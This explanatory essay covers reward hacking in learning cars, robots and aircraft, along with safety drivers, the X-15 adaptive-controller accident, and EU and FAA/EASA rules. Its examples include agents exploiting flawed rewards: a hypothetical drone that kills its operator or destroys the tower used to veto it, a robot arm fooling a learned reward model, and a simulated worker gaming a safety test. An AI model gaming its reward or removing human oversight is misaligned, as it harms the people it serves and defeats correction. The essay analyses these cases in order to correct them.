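Some exploits of this reward would not put people at risk. A car that avoids right turns may take longer routes and be safer as a result. Stopping can also be an exploit. In simulation, cars have stopped and blocked a motorway ramp to raise the average speed, which could cause a crash on a real ramp.

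### The limits of a human guard

A safety driver needs time to notice a problem, decide what to do and reach the brake. The table assumes that this takes 1.5 seconds and that the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second each second, which is reasonable for a dry road.

| Speed | Energy of a 500 kg car | Distance before braking starts | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.9 kJ | 4.2 m | 4.7 m |
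| 30 km/h | 17 kJ | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 48 kJ | 20.8 m | 34.6 m |
| 80 km/h | 123 kJ | 33.3 m | 68.6 m |

At the speed of the Twizy experiment, a driver could usually stop within five metres. A steering error leaves the driver less time, even on an empty road. If a car is 80 centimetres from the edge of its lane and moves sideways at one metre per second, it leaves the lane in 0.8 seconds, before the driver has reacted.

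The safety driver's job gets harder as the policy improves. The Twizy's safety driver had little chance to lose concentration, because the average training episode with compressed images lasted about 18 metres. Someone who takes over once a week has to stay just as alert through hours of uneventful driving. The safety driver would therefore be less attentive when an exploit appears late in training. The policy also learns less when takeovers are rare, as Kendall and colleagues point out, because the reward then contains little information about what the car still does wrong.

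The safety driver also has two jobs, preventing accidents and grading the policy. Taking over early helps with both, at least if the simulator result holds on real roads. But a company that counts few takeovers as progress gives its drivers a reason to wait a little longer before taking over.

### Learning from human drivers

Most early work on neural networks that drive trained them on recordings of human drivers instead of with rewards. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) calls this method, imitation learning, the dominant one. Researchers record what drivers see and do, then train a network to give the same commands. The network has no reward to hack, and it can train without moving a car.

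The main weakness of a network trained on recordings of human drivers is that it handles situations outside those recordings poorly. If the drivers always stayed near the centre of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from drifting towards the edge. One remedy is to add random disturbances to the driver's commands during recording, so that the car drifts and the driver has to correct it. Tampuu and colleagues consider this useful in simulation but possibly too dangerous on real roads. The driving system ChauffeurNet was instead trained on artificially altered trips, including some that ended in collisions or off the road.

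Some imitation methods also learn from takeovers, but they use the person's correction as an example of what to do, so the car learns how to return to its lane. The Twizy's reward signalled only that the episode was over. Neither method learns from a danger the person overlooks.

Recorded data can still make public roads part of a learning loop if a company records its cars in traffic, retrains their policy and installs the new version across the fleet. Each car's policy is fixed while it drives, but the fleet as a whole acts, learns and acts again. The company can, however, spend weeks testing a new version before any car uses it, whereas the Twizy's next policy was ready in 25 seconds.

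### European rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023) has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Ordinary cars fall outside it because they need type approval, a separate kind of safety certification. So do quadricycles, the legal category of the Twizy. The regulation does cover e-scooters and other road vehicles without type approval, though not the risks of driving them on public roads. Its rules on learning matter most for machines such as factory robots and warehouse vehicles:

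- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes that the machine makes while learning.
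- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The first rule is of limited use against reward hacking, because designers usually do not foresee the exploit. A limit on movement can work even against an unforeseen exploit. If the control system keeps a robot out of a stairwell, the robot cannot fall down the stairs, whatever behaviour its reward function favours. The delivery robot pressing against a wall is harder to catch. It is still within its movement limits, and a control system could detect that it had abandoned its task only if someone had defined the task better than the reward function does.

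Stricter checks apply before sale if the self-evolving part performs a safety function, such as detecting people. These checks do not apply to a policy that only chooses a route when a separate fixed system stops the machine.

The regulation also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing one enough to need new protective measures. The person who makes the change is responsible for the assessment. It is clear who that is when a technician installs new software, but less clear when the machine's own training algorithm changes the policy.

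The European Union changed the rules again with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, which removed machinery from most of the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the existing health and safety requirements remain fully applicable in the meantime.

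### What accident records can show

To attribute an injury to reward hacking during online training, an investigator would have to show that the policy was changing while the machine was in use, that the harmful behaviour earned high reward, and that training had made it more common. The investigator would need the reward function and earlier versions of the policy as well as a description of the collision.

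With those versions, the investigator could distinguish reward hacking from unsafe exploration. Engineers could run the version from just before the accident in a simulator or on a closed track, without random variation. If it repeats the dangerous behaviour, something the machine had learned probably caused the accident. If it drives normally, a random command is the more likely cause.

The obvious explanation for an accident may hide the underlying one. Suppose a car has learned to pass close to cyclists, and its safety driver brakes too late. A report that blames the driver would be correct but incomplete, because it would miss the reward function that made close passes common. Successful takeovers by safety drivers also hide exploits, since they prevent injuries that would otherwise be recorded. Published totals of takeovers, like those for the Twizy, do not show how many prevented a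 collision. An accident database could therefore contain no case labelled as reward hacking even if some had occurred.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will preserve some of this evidence for the machines it covers. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year, and a log of safety software versions for five. Authorities can request these records to check that a machine meets the rules, but the regulation does not give the public access to them. The records do not have to include every update to a policy that only performs the machine's task. The requirements due by August 2028 must also reflect Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers the reporting of serious incidents.

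## Aircraft that learn in flight

When a learning car behaves oddly, its safety driver can brake, and a stationary car is usually safer than a moving one. Stopping does not make an aircraft safe, because an aeroplane that slows too much loses lift and falls, and a drone falls as soon as its rotors stop. An aircraft is only safe once it has landed, which requires time, clear ground and working controls.

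### Seconds to recover

A drone that loses all lift at height $h$ reaches the ground after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

if we ignore air resistance. From 10 metres that is 1.4 seconds, and the drone lands at about 50 km/h. A safety driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would still be reaching for the controls.

More height gives more time, but higher speed brings another danger. At its stalling speed $v_s$, an aeroplane's wing can only just carry the aeroplane's weight. If the pilot or a policy pulls the nose up sharply at a higher speed $v$, the wing can briefly produce a lift of

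$$n = \left(\frac{v}{v_s}\right)^2$$

times the weight. A typical light aeroplane has to withstand 3.8 times its weight without lasting damage and 5.7 times without breaking. At twice the stalling speed, a sudden full pull can produce a load of 4, and at two and a half times the stalling speed a load of 6.25. A single exploratory command at cruising speed could therefore break the wing.

A spin at low altitude is a trap, as defined earlier, because no policy can recover the aircraft before it hits the ground.

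### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber carried it up and released it, and it then climbed as high as 67 miles. On such a flight the air goes from dense to almost absent and back within minutes. The force on a control surface depends on the dynamic pressure

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$$

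where $\rho$ is the density of the air and $v$ the speed. In thin air a surface has to move a long way to correct an unwanted rotation. In dense air the same movement is far too much. Engineers call the ratio of correction to error the gain.

On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gain. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96 controller, which adjusted the gain automatically in flight. Its designers wanted the gain to be as high as the aircraft could tolerate, because that gave the best response. When the gain is slightly too high, each correction overshoots and the control surfaces start to swing back and forth. The MH-96 detected the limit indirectly from this oscillation, raising the gain while the swings were small and lowering it when they grew.

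The method usually worked well. It improved handling most during reentry, when conditions changed fastest, and pilots did not notice when the gain was somewhat off. But the oscillation was only a proxy for the limit of stability. Turbulence or frequent stick movements also moved the surfaces, and the controller then reduced the gain even though the aircraft was stable.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct it in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

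| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | An experiment's electric motor starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the nose starts drifting slowly to the right |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to direct control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in thin air, but leaves the MH-96 on |
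| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into a 45-degree dive, upside down |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 drives the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they can move |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

According to RallyPoint's *The Loss of Maj. Michael Adams in X-15A-3*, Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet with a good chance of rolling upright and landing, but the oscillation prevented the MH-96 from lowering the gain as the air thickened.

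The dive began at 4.7 times the speed of sound, so the aircraft was losing about a kilometre of height per second. Air density roughly doubles with every five kilometres of descent. At constant speed, the force from a given movement of a control surface would therefore have doubled every five seconds and grown about tenfold in the 17 seconds before break-up. A gain that suited the top of the dive was soon far too high. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation itself produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* adds that the accelerations incapacitated Adams, who died.

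Barshi and colleagues trace the start of the accident to the arcing motor, not the adaptive controller. Nobody had tested the motor for conditions at high altitude. They also fault ground controllers, who had clear signs of malfunction but kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. However, engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and turning the system off when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

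The MH-96 accident is evidence that self-adjustment can destroy an aircraft within seconds, but it is not a case of reward hacking. The controller followed a fixed rule for changing the gain. It had no reward to maximise, did not try out actions to see which scored best, and had not learned to oscillate through training. It does resemble a machine with a flawed reward, because it adjusted itself to a measurable proxy for what its designers wanted. The proxy was close to their goal in ordinary flight but not in the dive, where the controller continued to act on it.

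*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace flight in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how many hours people have flown with such systems.

### Small drones that learn in the air

At the other extreme, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University crashed a drone on purpose. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, wanted a small commercial quadrotor to fly around indoors without hitting anything. Most earlier datasets showed drones flying well, so they contained few examples of what to avoid. Gandhi and colleagues proceeded as follows:

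1. The drone flew in a random direction until it hit something, which its motion sensors registered.
2. The researchers split the camera images from each flight into two groups. Images from the early part of the flight showed open space, and images from just before the collision showed an obstacle ahead.
3. A neural network learned to tell the two groups apart.
4. In later flights, the drone went straight on if the network judged the view ahead to be clear and otherwise turned towards the clearer side.

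"Learning to Fly by Crashing" reports 11,500 collisions in 20 indoor environments over about 40 hours of flight, or nearly five collisions a minute. The four-legged robot that learned to walk in an office and on cobblestones fell about once a minute.

The collisions did little harm because they involved so little energy. A drone of about 400 grams moving at two metres per second carries 0.8 joules, while the X-15 at the start of its dive carried more than six billion. The drone also had a protective hull and cost little to replace, so a collision was not irreversible. The collisions were not exploits either, because the researchers wanted them and used no reward. The network learned from recorded images after the flights, so the drone did not change its policy in the air. The experiment shows that a flying machine can collide thousands of times without serious harm if it is light, slow and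 indoors.

Preiss, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization*, went further and changed a quadrotor's controller during flight, with no pauses or resets. Their method, M-GAPS, starts from an ordinary flight controller and adjusts its settings $\theta$, such as how strongly the drone corrects an error in position. The basic step is

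$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, G_t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $G_t$ estimates how the latest cost would have changed with different settings. The estimate comes from a mathematical model of how the drone moves, so the drone does not have to try random commands to find out. In real flights, M-GAPS found near-optimal settings faster than methods that divide the flight into artificial episodes. It also adapted quickly to strong wind and an added load that the model did not include.

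The drone does learn in flight, but two features of the design make this much safer than open-ended trial and error. The drone starts with a controller that can already fly, and learning can change only that controller's settings, so any exploit would have to be some combination of them. The MH-96 had a similar limit, because it adjusted gains within a conventional control system, but one bad combination was still enough to cause harm.

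Preiss and colleagues point out that their method is more flexible than classic adaptive control because designers can choose the cost function and even change it during flight. But a poorly chosen cost function can cause the same problems as a flawed reward. For example, one that measured only tracking accuracy could favour settings that overheat the motors, as Neuroflight's oscillating commands could.

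### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other using only guns. The winning program, which the company Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights.

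The program often attacked head-on, firing accurately just before the two aircraft passed each other. Air Force training rules forbid such gun attacks because the aircraft might collide, so human pilots do not practise them. The program also received its opponent's exact position at all times, which a human pilot does not.

An invented example shows why a reward for winning would favour such attacks. Suppose a head-on attack wins 70 percent of fights and causes a collision in 2 percent, while slower manoeuvring wins 60 percent and never causes a collision. With one point per win, the head-on attack scores higher, even if every collision counts as a loss. In a simulator, 500 practice fights using the head-on attack would include about ten collisions, each recorded only as a lost fight. In real flight, those collisions would destroy about twenty aircraft.

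Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers intended. If they only wanted a program that wins simulated gunfights, the head-on attack was good play. But DARPA's wider programme, Air Combat Evolution, aimed for one that could practise with human pilots in real aircraft, and for that purpose the scoring omitted a condition that every pilot takes for granted.

Engineers trained the programs in simulation, including to follow safety rules such as minimum distances from other aircraft, before any of them flew a real fighter. The programs then flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for testing experimental control software, with two pilots aboard ready to take over. Engineers revised the programs' software between flights.

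Learned policies first flew the X-62A in December 2022. According to DARPA, the team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finally flew nose-to-nose against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots did not have to take over during these dogfights.

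If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they were 1.1 seconds from colliding when they were 2,000 feet apart. A safety pilot who takes 1.5 seconds to react could not have prevented a collision. At that range, safety depended on what the policy had learned beforehand and on automatic limits.

The trials are the clearest example in aviation of offline correction. The simulated fights revealed dangerous head-on attacks without physical harm, and engineers dealt with the behaviour before a policy controlled a real aircraft. But the attacks were easy to notice because the fights took place in public with expert commentary, and a subtler fault might have been missed.

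### The drone that attacked its operator

The most famous story of reward hacking by an aircraft describes a simulation that was never run. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's report of his talk described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator having the final say on each attack. In this account, the drone killed the operator because refusals kept it from earning points. After training penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

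News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and in early June the society added a correction. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story helps show what an exploit requires, though it is not evidence of what learning machines do. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. The table gives the points for three policies under different rules.

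| Policy | Drone may fire unless told not to | Same rule, with 5 points off for killing the operator | Drone may fire only when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Kill the operator first | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Destroy the tower first | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Attacking the operator or the tower would raise the drone's score only if the drone could fire without an explicit order and the designers awarded points for forbidden targets. If it needed an order to fire, it could earn no points after the attack. If a site counted only when the operator had approved the strike, the drone would have no reason to remove the operator.

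The table also explains the second half of the story. A penalty for killing the operator makes that policy worse than obeying, but doesn't change the value of destroying the tower. A rule against firing without an order removes the advantage of both policies, and of any other way to get the forbidden points.

Finally, the drone has to discover the exploit. A drone that learns by trial and error would first have to attack the operator by chance during training. Somebody would therefore have to build a simulator in which the drone can destroy the operator and the tower, and in which destroying them stops the orders. A system that could plan using general knowledge of how operators and radios work might not need such trials, but the drone in the story learned from points.

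This discovery would hurt nobody in a simulator, and engineers could see it in the records. A drone learning by trial and error in real flight would have to kill someone to find the same exploit. The scenario therefore supports the claim that simulation is the safer place to find such flaws, if someone includes the operator in the simulation and checks the results before the drone flies.

### Learned and learning AI in aviation rules

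In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a system "learned AI" if it stays fixed in operation and "learning AI" if it continues to change. The FAA avoids the terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think they refer to an internet connection.

Learned AI is a frozen policy, so a manufacturer can test it during design and ask the regulator to approve that exact version. The manufacturer may record data in service and train an improved version on the ground, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the policy can be updated.

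Learning AI does not fit this process. A controller that adjusted itself 50 times a second would produce 180,000 versions in an hour of flight, too many to approve one by one. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It warns that a learning system might become less safe as it adapts, and that new rules might be needed, such as constant monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority. In 2024 it expected work on learning AI to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, but thought regulators might agree on methods for safety-critical learned AI within three to five years.

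In its roadmap, the FAA accepts more risk in research flights and small drones than in airliners, and it sees research flights and small drones as places to gain experience with AI. Gandhi's colliding quadrotor and the X-62A belong to these categories.

Another principle in the FAA's roadmap is that people should treat AI as a computer or algorithm, because describing it as a person makes it unclear who is responsible. By that principle, people discussing Hamilton's imaginary drone should ask why its designers awarded points for targets that the operator had forbidden.

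*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because a wrong recommendation poses little danger and the pilot still makes the decision. The FAA's first approvals concern modest, fixed models like this one.

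The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general rules instead of individual projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency at first planned to accept only systems trained offline on labelled examples, and to keep machine learning out of the components whose failure would be most dangerous. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents this as its response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

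The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone pilots, reports that the proposal's scope clause, DS.AI.010, excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Such an exclusion leaves a manufacturer of a learning aircraft without agreed specifications to meet, although it does not ban the aircraft.

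The proposal also leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, which train on datasets without a reward, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. A policy like those on the X-62A, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and then frozen, would therefore fall outside the specifications even though it learns nothing in flight.

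On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft third issue of its Concept Paper on AI, which sets out the evidence it expects from manufacturers. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be far away or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) still lists reinforcement learning among the "emerging technologies", next to large language models.

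Guidance on reinforcement learning would not by itself allow aircraft to learn in flight, because a manufacturer can train a policy with rewards on the ground and freeze it before take-off. Even fixed systems present difficulties. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, finds that certification methods need significant advances before machine learning can safely perform critical functions in aircraft.

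## Why a flawed reward is easier to correct offline

Aviation regulators prefer AI that stays fixed in flight, partly because engineers can then test every change on the ground. The same reasoning applies to flawed reward functions. Engineers may need only minutes to rewrite one, but they have to find the flaw first and check afterwards that the new version works.

| Step | In simulation | On hardware |
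|---|---|---|
| Notice the exploit | Repetitions cost only computing time | Every repetition has real effects |
| Reproduce it | Reload a saved state in seconds | Rebuild the situation by hand and let the machine misbehave again |
| Find the cause | Read any force, position or contact | Rely on the sensors the machine carries |
| Change the reward or simulator | Edit either one | Edit the reward |
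| Retrain | Run many copies at once | Use one machine in real time, with wear and resets |
| Retest | Run thousands of trials and let some end in a crash | Run slow trials that may cause damage |
| Release | The policy meets real physics for the first time | The policy has already worked on the real machine |

Editing the reward costs about the same either way. Hardware has the advantage only at release.

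### Noticing the exploit

People can miss an exploit even in simulation. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a simulated humanoid that learned to walk on rough terrain. Bora had removed a penalty for twisting the waist because it came from the settings for another robot, which turns at the hips. The policy then kept the waist twisted to its 45-degree limit on every step. It earned a higher reward than the later, corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and had a lower fall rate (2.8 percent against 5.3 percent). In simulation, the mistake wasted only computing time, but a real humanoid would have pressed its waist joint against the stop for as long as its engineers trusted those numbers.

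A rising success rate can be misleading too. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that estimates from camera images whether the robot has followed its instruction. Training raised the success rate from 17.2 to 27.4 percent, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead, from 14.1 to 25.0 percent.

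Before training, Robometer had passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85 percent of the time. But it scored a success above an attempt on the wrong drawer only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Most failures in the check were attempts that achieved little, which Robometer recognised easily.

Luo and colleagues could measure the problem because their simulator recorded how far each drawer had moved, although Robometer was not given this information. A real robot has no such record. USC RASC's *From generalists to specialists* explains that rewards typically come from a simulator with privileged information, so robots that learn in the real world need rewards based on images. Engineers could fit a sensor to every real drawer, but they would first have to suspect that the drawers were the problem.

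### Reproducing it and finding the cause

A simulator can restore the world as well as the policy, so engineers can replay a failure exactly, as often as they like, if they also save the random numbers that training used. AIhub's *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that real environments usually have no reset mechanism. Even a careful reset by hand would not reproduce a run exactly. On the Open Ant, the delay between a motor command and the next sensor reading depends on how long the computer takes to choose an action, and Lupu and colleagues found that learning performance could vary between computers.

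Full access to the simulator's state also lets engineers change only one part of a scene. Luo and colleagues suspected that Robometer was rewarding the movement of any drawer. In each recorded attempt, they returned the objects that the instruction did not name to their starting positions and rendered the images again. When Robometer scored the new images, an arm that had opened the wrong drawer seemed to have achieved nothing. Training with this repaired reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Doing the same on a real robot would require editing the camera images.

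An invented example shows why the repair works. Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for training that penalises large departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy gives each attempt $x$ a probability of

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, training would change the outcomes as follows:

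| Outcome | Before training | Flawed score | After training | Repaired score | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.80 | 34% | 0.80 | 40% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.20 | 10% |
| Little progress | 69% | 0.20 | 41% | 0.20 | 49% |

Under the flawed score, training makes the robot choose both drawers more often, in place of attempts that achieve little, even though the right drawer scores higher. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace. Engineers can check this before training, using only attempts by the initial policy. In a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. Training raised the error rate from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

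Engineers often guess wrong about the cause of a failure. Bora wanted the humanoid to lift one leg and tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none worked. The problem was the pose the robot was supposed to copy, which put its centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the standing foot, so it would fall over whatever its reward. Bora did all the training on a laptop, where seven failed attempts are tolerable. On a real 69-kilogram machine, each would have meant another round of training and probably more falls.

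Even complete information does not always reveal the cause. In one simulated run, the Open Ant's performance fell to almost nothing after about 40 hours of learning and later recovered. The physical robot did something similar, and Lupu and colleagues still do not know why.

### Correcting the Open Ant's simulator

The policies that made the simulated Ant slide forward by jittering its feet switched rapidly between extreme commands. Lupu and colleagues stopped the sliding by changing two groups of contact settings, *solref* and *solimp*, in the MuJoCo simulator. They also added a test, involving no learning, that sends rapid commands to the motors and checks whether the robot drifts across the floor. Because the test targets the faulty physics rather than a particular policy, engineers can rerun it after any change to the simulator.

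The team also made the simulated motors more realistic. To measure a joint's stiffness, they stood one of the robot's legs on a kitchen scale, pushed it down in small steps and read the force. The simulated motors still reacted too sharply to small errors, which could cause jerky movements, so the team slowed the motors' response with a time constant of 0.12 seconds.

The repair was easy, but it only partly supports training in simulation, because the reward function was sound and stayed the same. The exploit existed only because the simulated physics was wrong, and Lupu and colleagues point out that learning on hardware avoids this kind of failure. It was also the physical robot that showed the movement could not work.

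### Correcting a reward for safety tests

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes a correction to the reward itself. The researchers wanted to find situations in which a mobile robot, built to carry parts around a car factory, would hit a worker. They connected the robot's real control software to a simulator and trained a simulated worker to cause collisions. At each time step, the worker earned

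$$r = \begin{cases} 100 \text{ to } 200 & \text{in a collision} \\ e^{-d} & \text{near the moving robot without contact} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance between them in metres. The small reward for coming close was there to guide the worker towards collisions.

Instead, the worker often walked in front of the robot until its laser scanner triggered an emergency stop. The worker then stepped aside so the robot would start again, and repeated this until the 30-second limit. At half a metre from the moving robot, the worker earned 0.61 points per step. Ignoring discounting, 165 such steps were worth as much as the mildest collision, and a collision ended the run.

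This behaviour sometimes stalled the simulations completely, so it was hard to miss. The researchers first added a rule that ended a run if the worker stayed in the scanner's field too long without a collision. That reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then changed the reward so that each run earned points only once, at its end, for its riskiest moment. Under the new rule, 165 steps at half a metre earn 0.61 points in total, while a collision still earns at least 100.

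With the corrected reward, the hacking no longer appeared, and a test of up to 20,000 runs took 34 hours on average, compared with 57 hours under the old reward. Across the 27 tests with each version, the flaw had added about 600 hours of computing. The corrected version also found more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19.

This is a single case study, and the researchers do not claim that their findings hold generally. Still, it shows the value of tests in which a collision is a useful result, since no laboratory could ask a person to try to get hit by a real robot thousands of times. The flaw could have had physical consequences later, because a simulated worker that is rewarded for near misses finds fewer of the faults that might injure someone in the factory.

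### Retraining on many simulated robots

After changing a reward, engineers usually have to retrain the policy, often several times, because results vary from run to run. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, which would have taken one robot roughly 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years without a break. An appendix to their paper gives the number as 6,912, which would have taken one robot more than ten years.

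The physical Ant broke one leg in 20 hours of learning. At that rate, 30,000 hours would break about 1,500 legs, which would take about 250 hours to repair. One break is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but even a tenth as many breaks would be a serious burden.

Bora's humanoid trained as 2,048 simulated copies at once. Over 13,500 rounds, they gathered about 3,700 hours (five months) of experience on one laptop. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues did eight training runs with Robometer's reward and eight with the simulator's own record of success. Each run had 5,040 attempts. If a real arm needed one minute per attempt, including the time to close the drawers, the 16 runs would take eight weeks nonstop.

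The speed of simulation matters most when engineers can use the result directly on a real robot. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) reports that the robotics company Figure collected years' worth of simulated walking data in a few hours, and that the real robot then walked "with no tweaks or changes". Lee adds that this strategy works less well for many other tasks.

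Even for walking, a simulator may rank policies wrongly. Lupu and colleagues ran ten policies on the physical Ant, with simulated speeds spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres per second. The policy that was fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot. The ranking might have been more accurate if the team had varied the simulated physics during training, a common way to make policies less dependent on the simulator's exact settings.

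### Retesting before release

Some retesting therefore still happens on the real robot, and this is slow. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who told a recent workshop that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because a clear result takes so long to get once robots perform fairly well. By standard statistics, engineers need about 2,300 trials of each policy to reliably tell one that fails 2 percent of the time from one that fails 1 percent of the time. At two minutes per trial, that is about 77 hours of robot time per policy.

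Luo and colleagues tested their drawer policies on a real arm, with 120 trials in each condition. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials before training, 24.2 percent after training with the flawed reward and 10.8 percent after training with the repaired one. Both the flaw and the correction had carried over from the simulator to the real robot. But with so few trials, the true difference in error rate between the two rewards could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 23 percentage points.

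Running more simulated trials helps only if the test is sound. Bora pushed a group of walking robots sideways to see how many would fall. A push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 percent of them, while one of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50 percent. This happened because all the robots had started at the same moment, so every push caught them at the same point in their stride. Adding more robots would only have made the wrong number more precise. When Bora pushed each robot at a random time, across four directions, the weaker push knocked over 3 percent and the stronger one 47 percent.

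### Bringing real scenes into the simulator

If simulators could copy real scenes accurately, more learning could take place in simulation, where mistakes are easier to correct. Kyle Vedder predicts in his 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics will move in this direction. He starts with language models, which first learned by imitating text. Imitation encouraged them to guess confidently when they did not know an answer, because a confident guess usually resembles the right answer more than an admission of doubt does. Reinforcement learning, which scores a whole attempt by its result, made them more reliable.

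Vedder believes robots are still at the imitation stage and have reliability problems. People cannot keep correcting them by hand for every new task, so robots will also need reinforcement learning. He is confident that robotics will settle on a method he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which means copying a real task into a simulator, training there and transferring the resulting policy to the robot. By "traditional" he presumably means simulators that calculate physics from explicit rules, rather than neural networks that predict what happens next.

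The comparison with language models is imperfect because a simulated drawer only resembles a real one, while a mathematics problem is the same in training and in use. Scoring attempts by their results also favours exploits whenever the score is flawed, so Vedder's approach would make reward hacking easier to correct but not less common.

Some companies already work this way. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that records a real task, rebuilds it as a simulation, and varies the objects, lighting and physics. The company reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations work on several kinds of real robot, and that simulated tests predict which policies will do better on hardware. The Open Ant's simulator could not reliably predict this, but it was simpler and the team had tuned it by hand.

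Supporters of run-time learning object that a simulation can contain only what its builders knew when they made it. Designers could hardly have predicted how dust would change the friction of the Open Ant's floor. A scene rebuilt from a recording would show the floor as it was that day. Engineers could record it again and retrain, which may be good enough for slow changes such as wear. But a robot that picks up a load of unknown weight has to adapt within seconds, and only learning or adjustment on the machine itself is fast enough.

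### Pausing and rolling back a real machine

Engineers can also pause a machine that learns on hardware, reload an earlier policy and rewrite the reward. This may be enough to correct it if the exploit did little harm before anyone noticed, as when the delivery robot spun its wheels against a brick wall.

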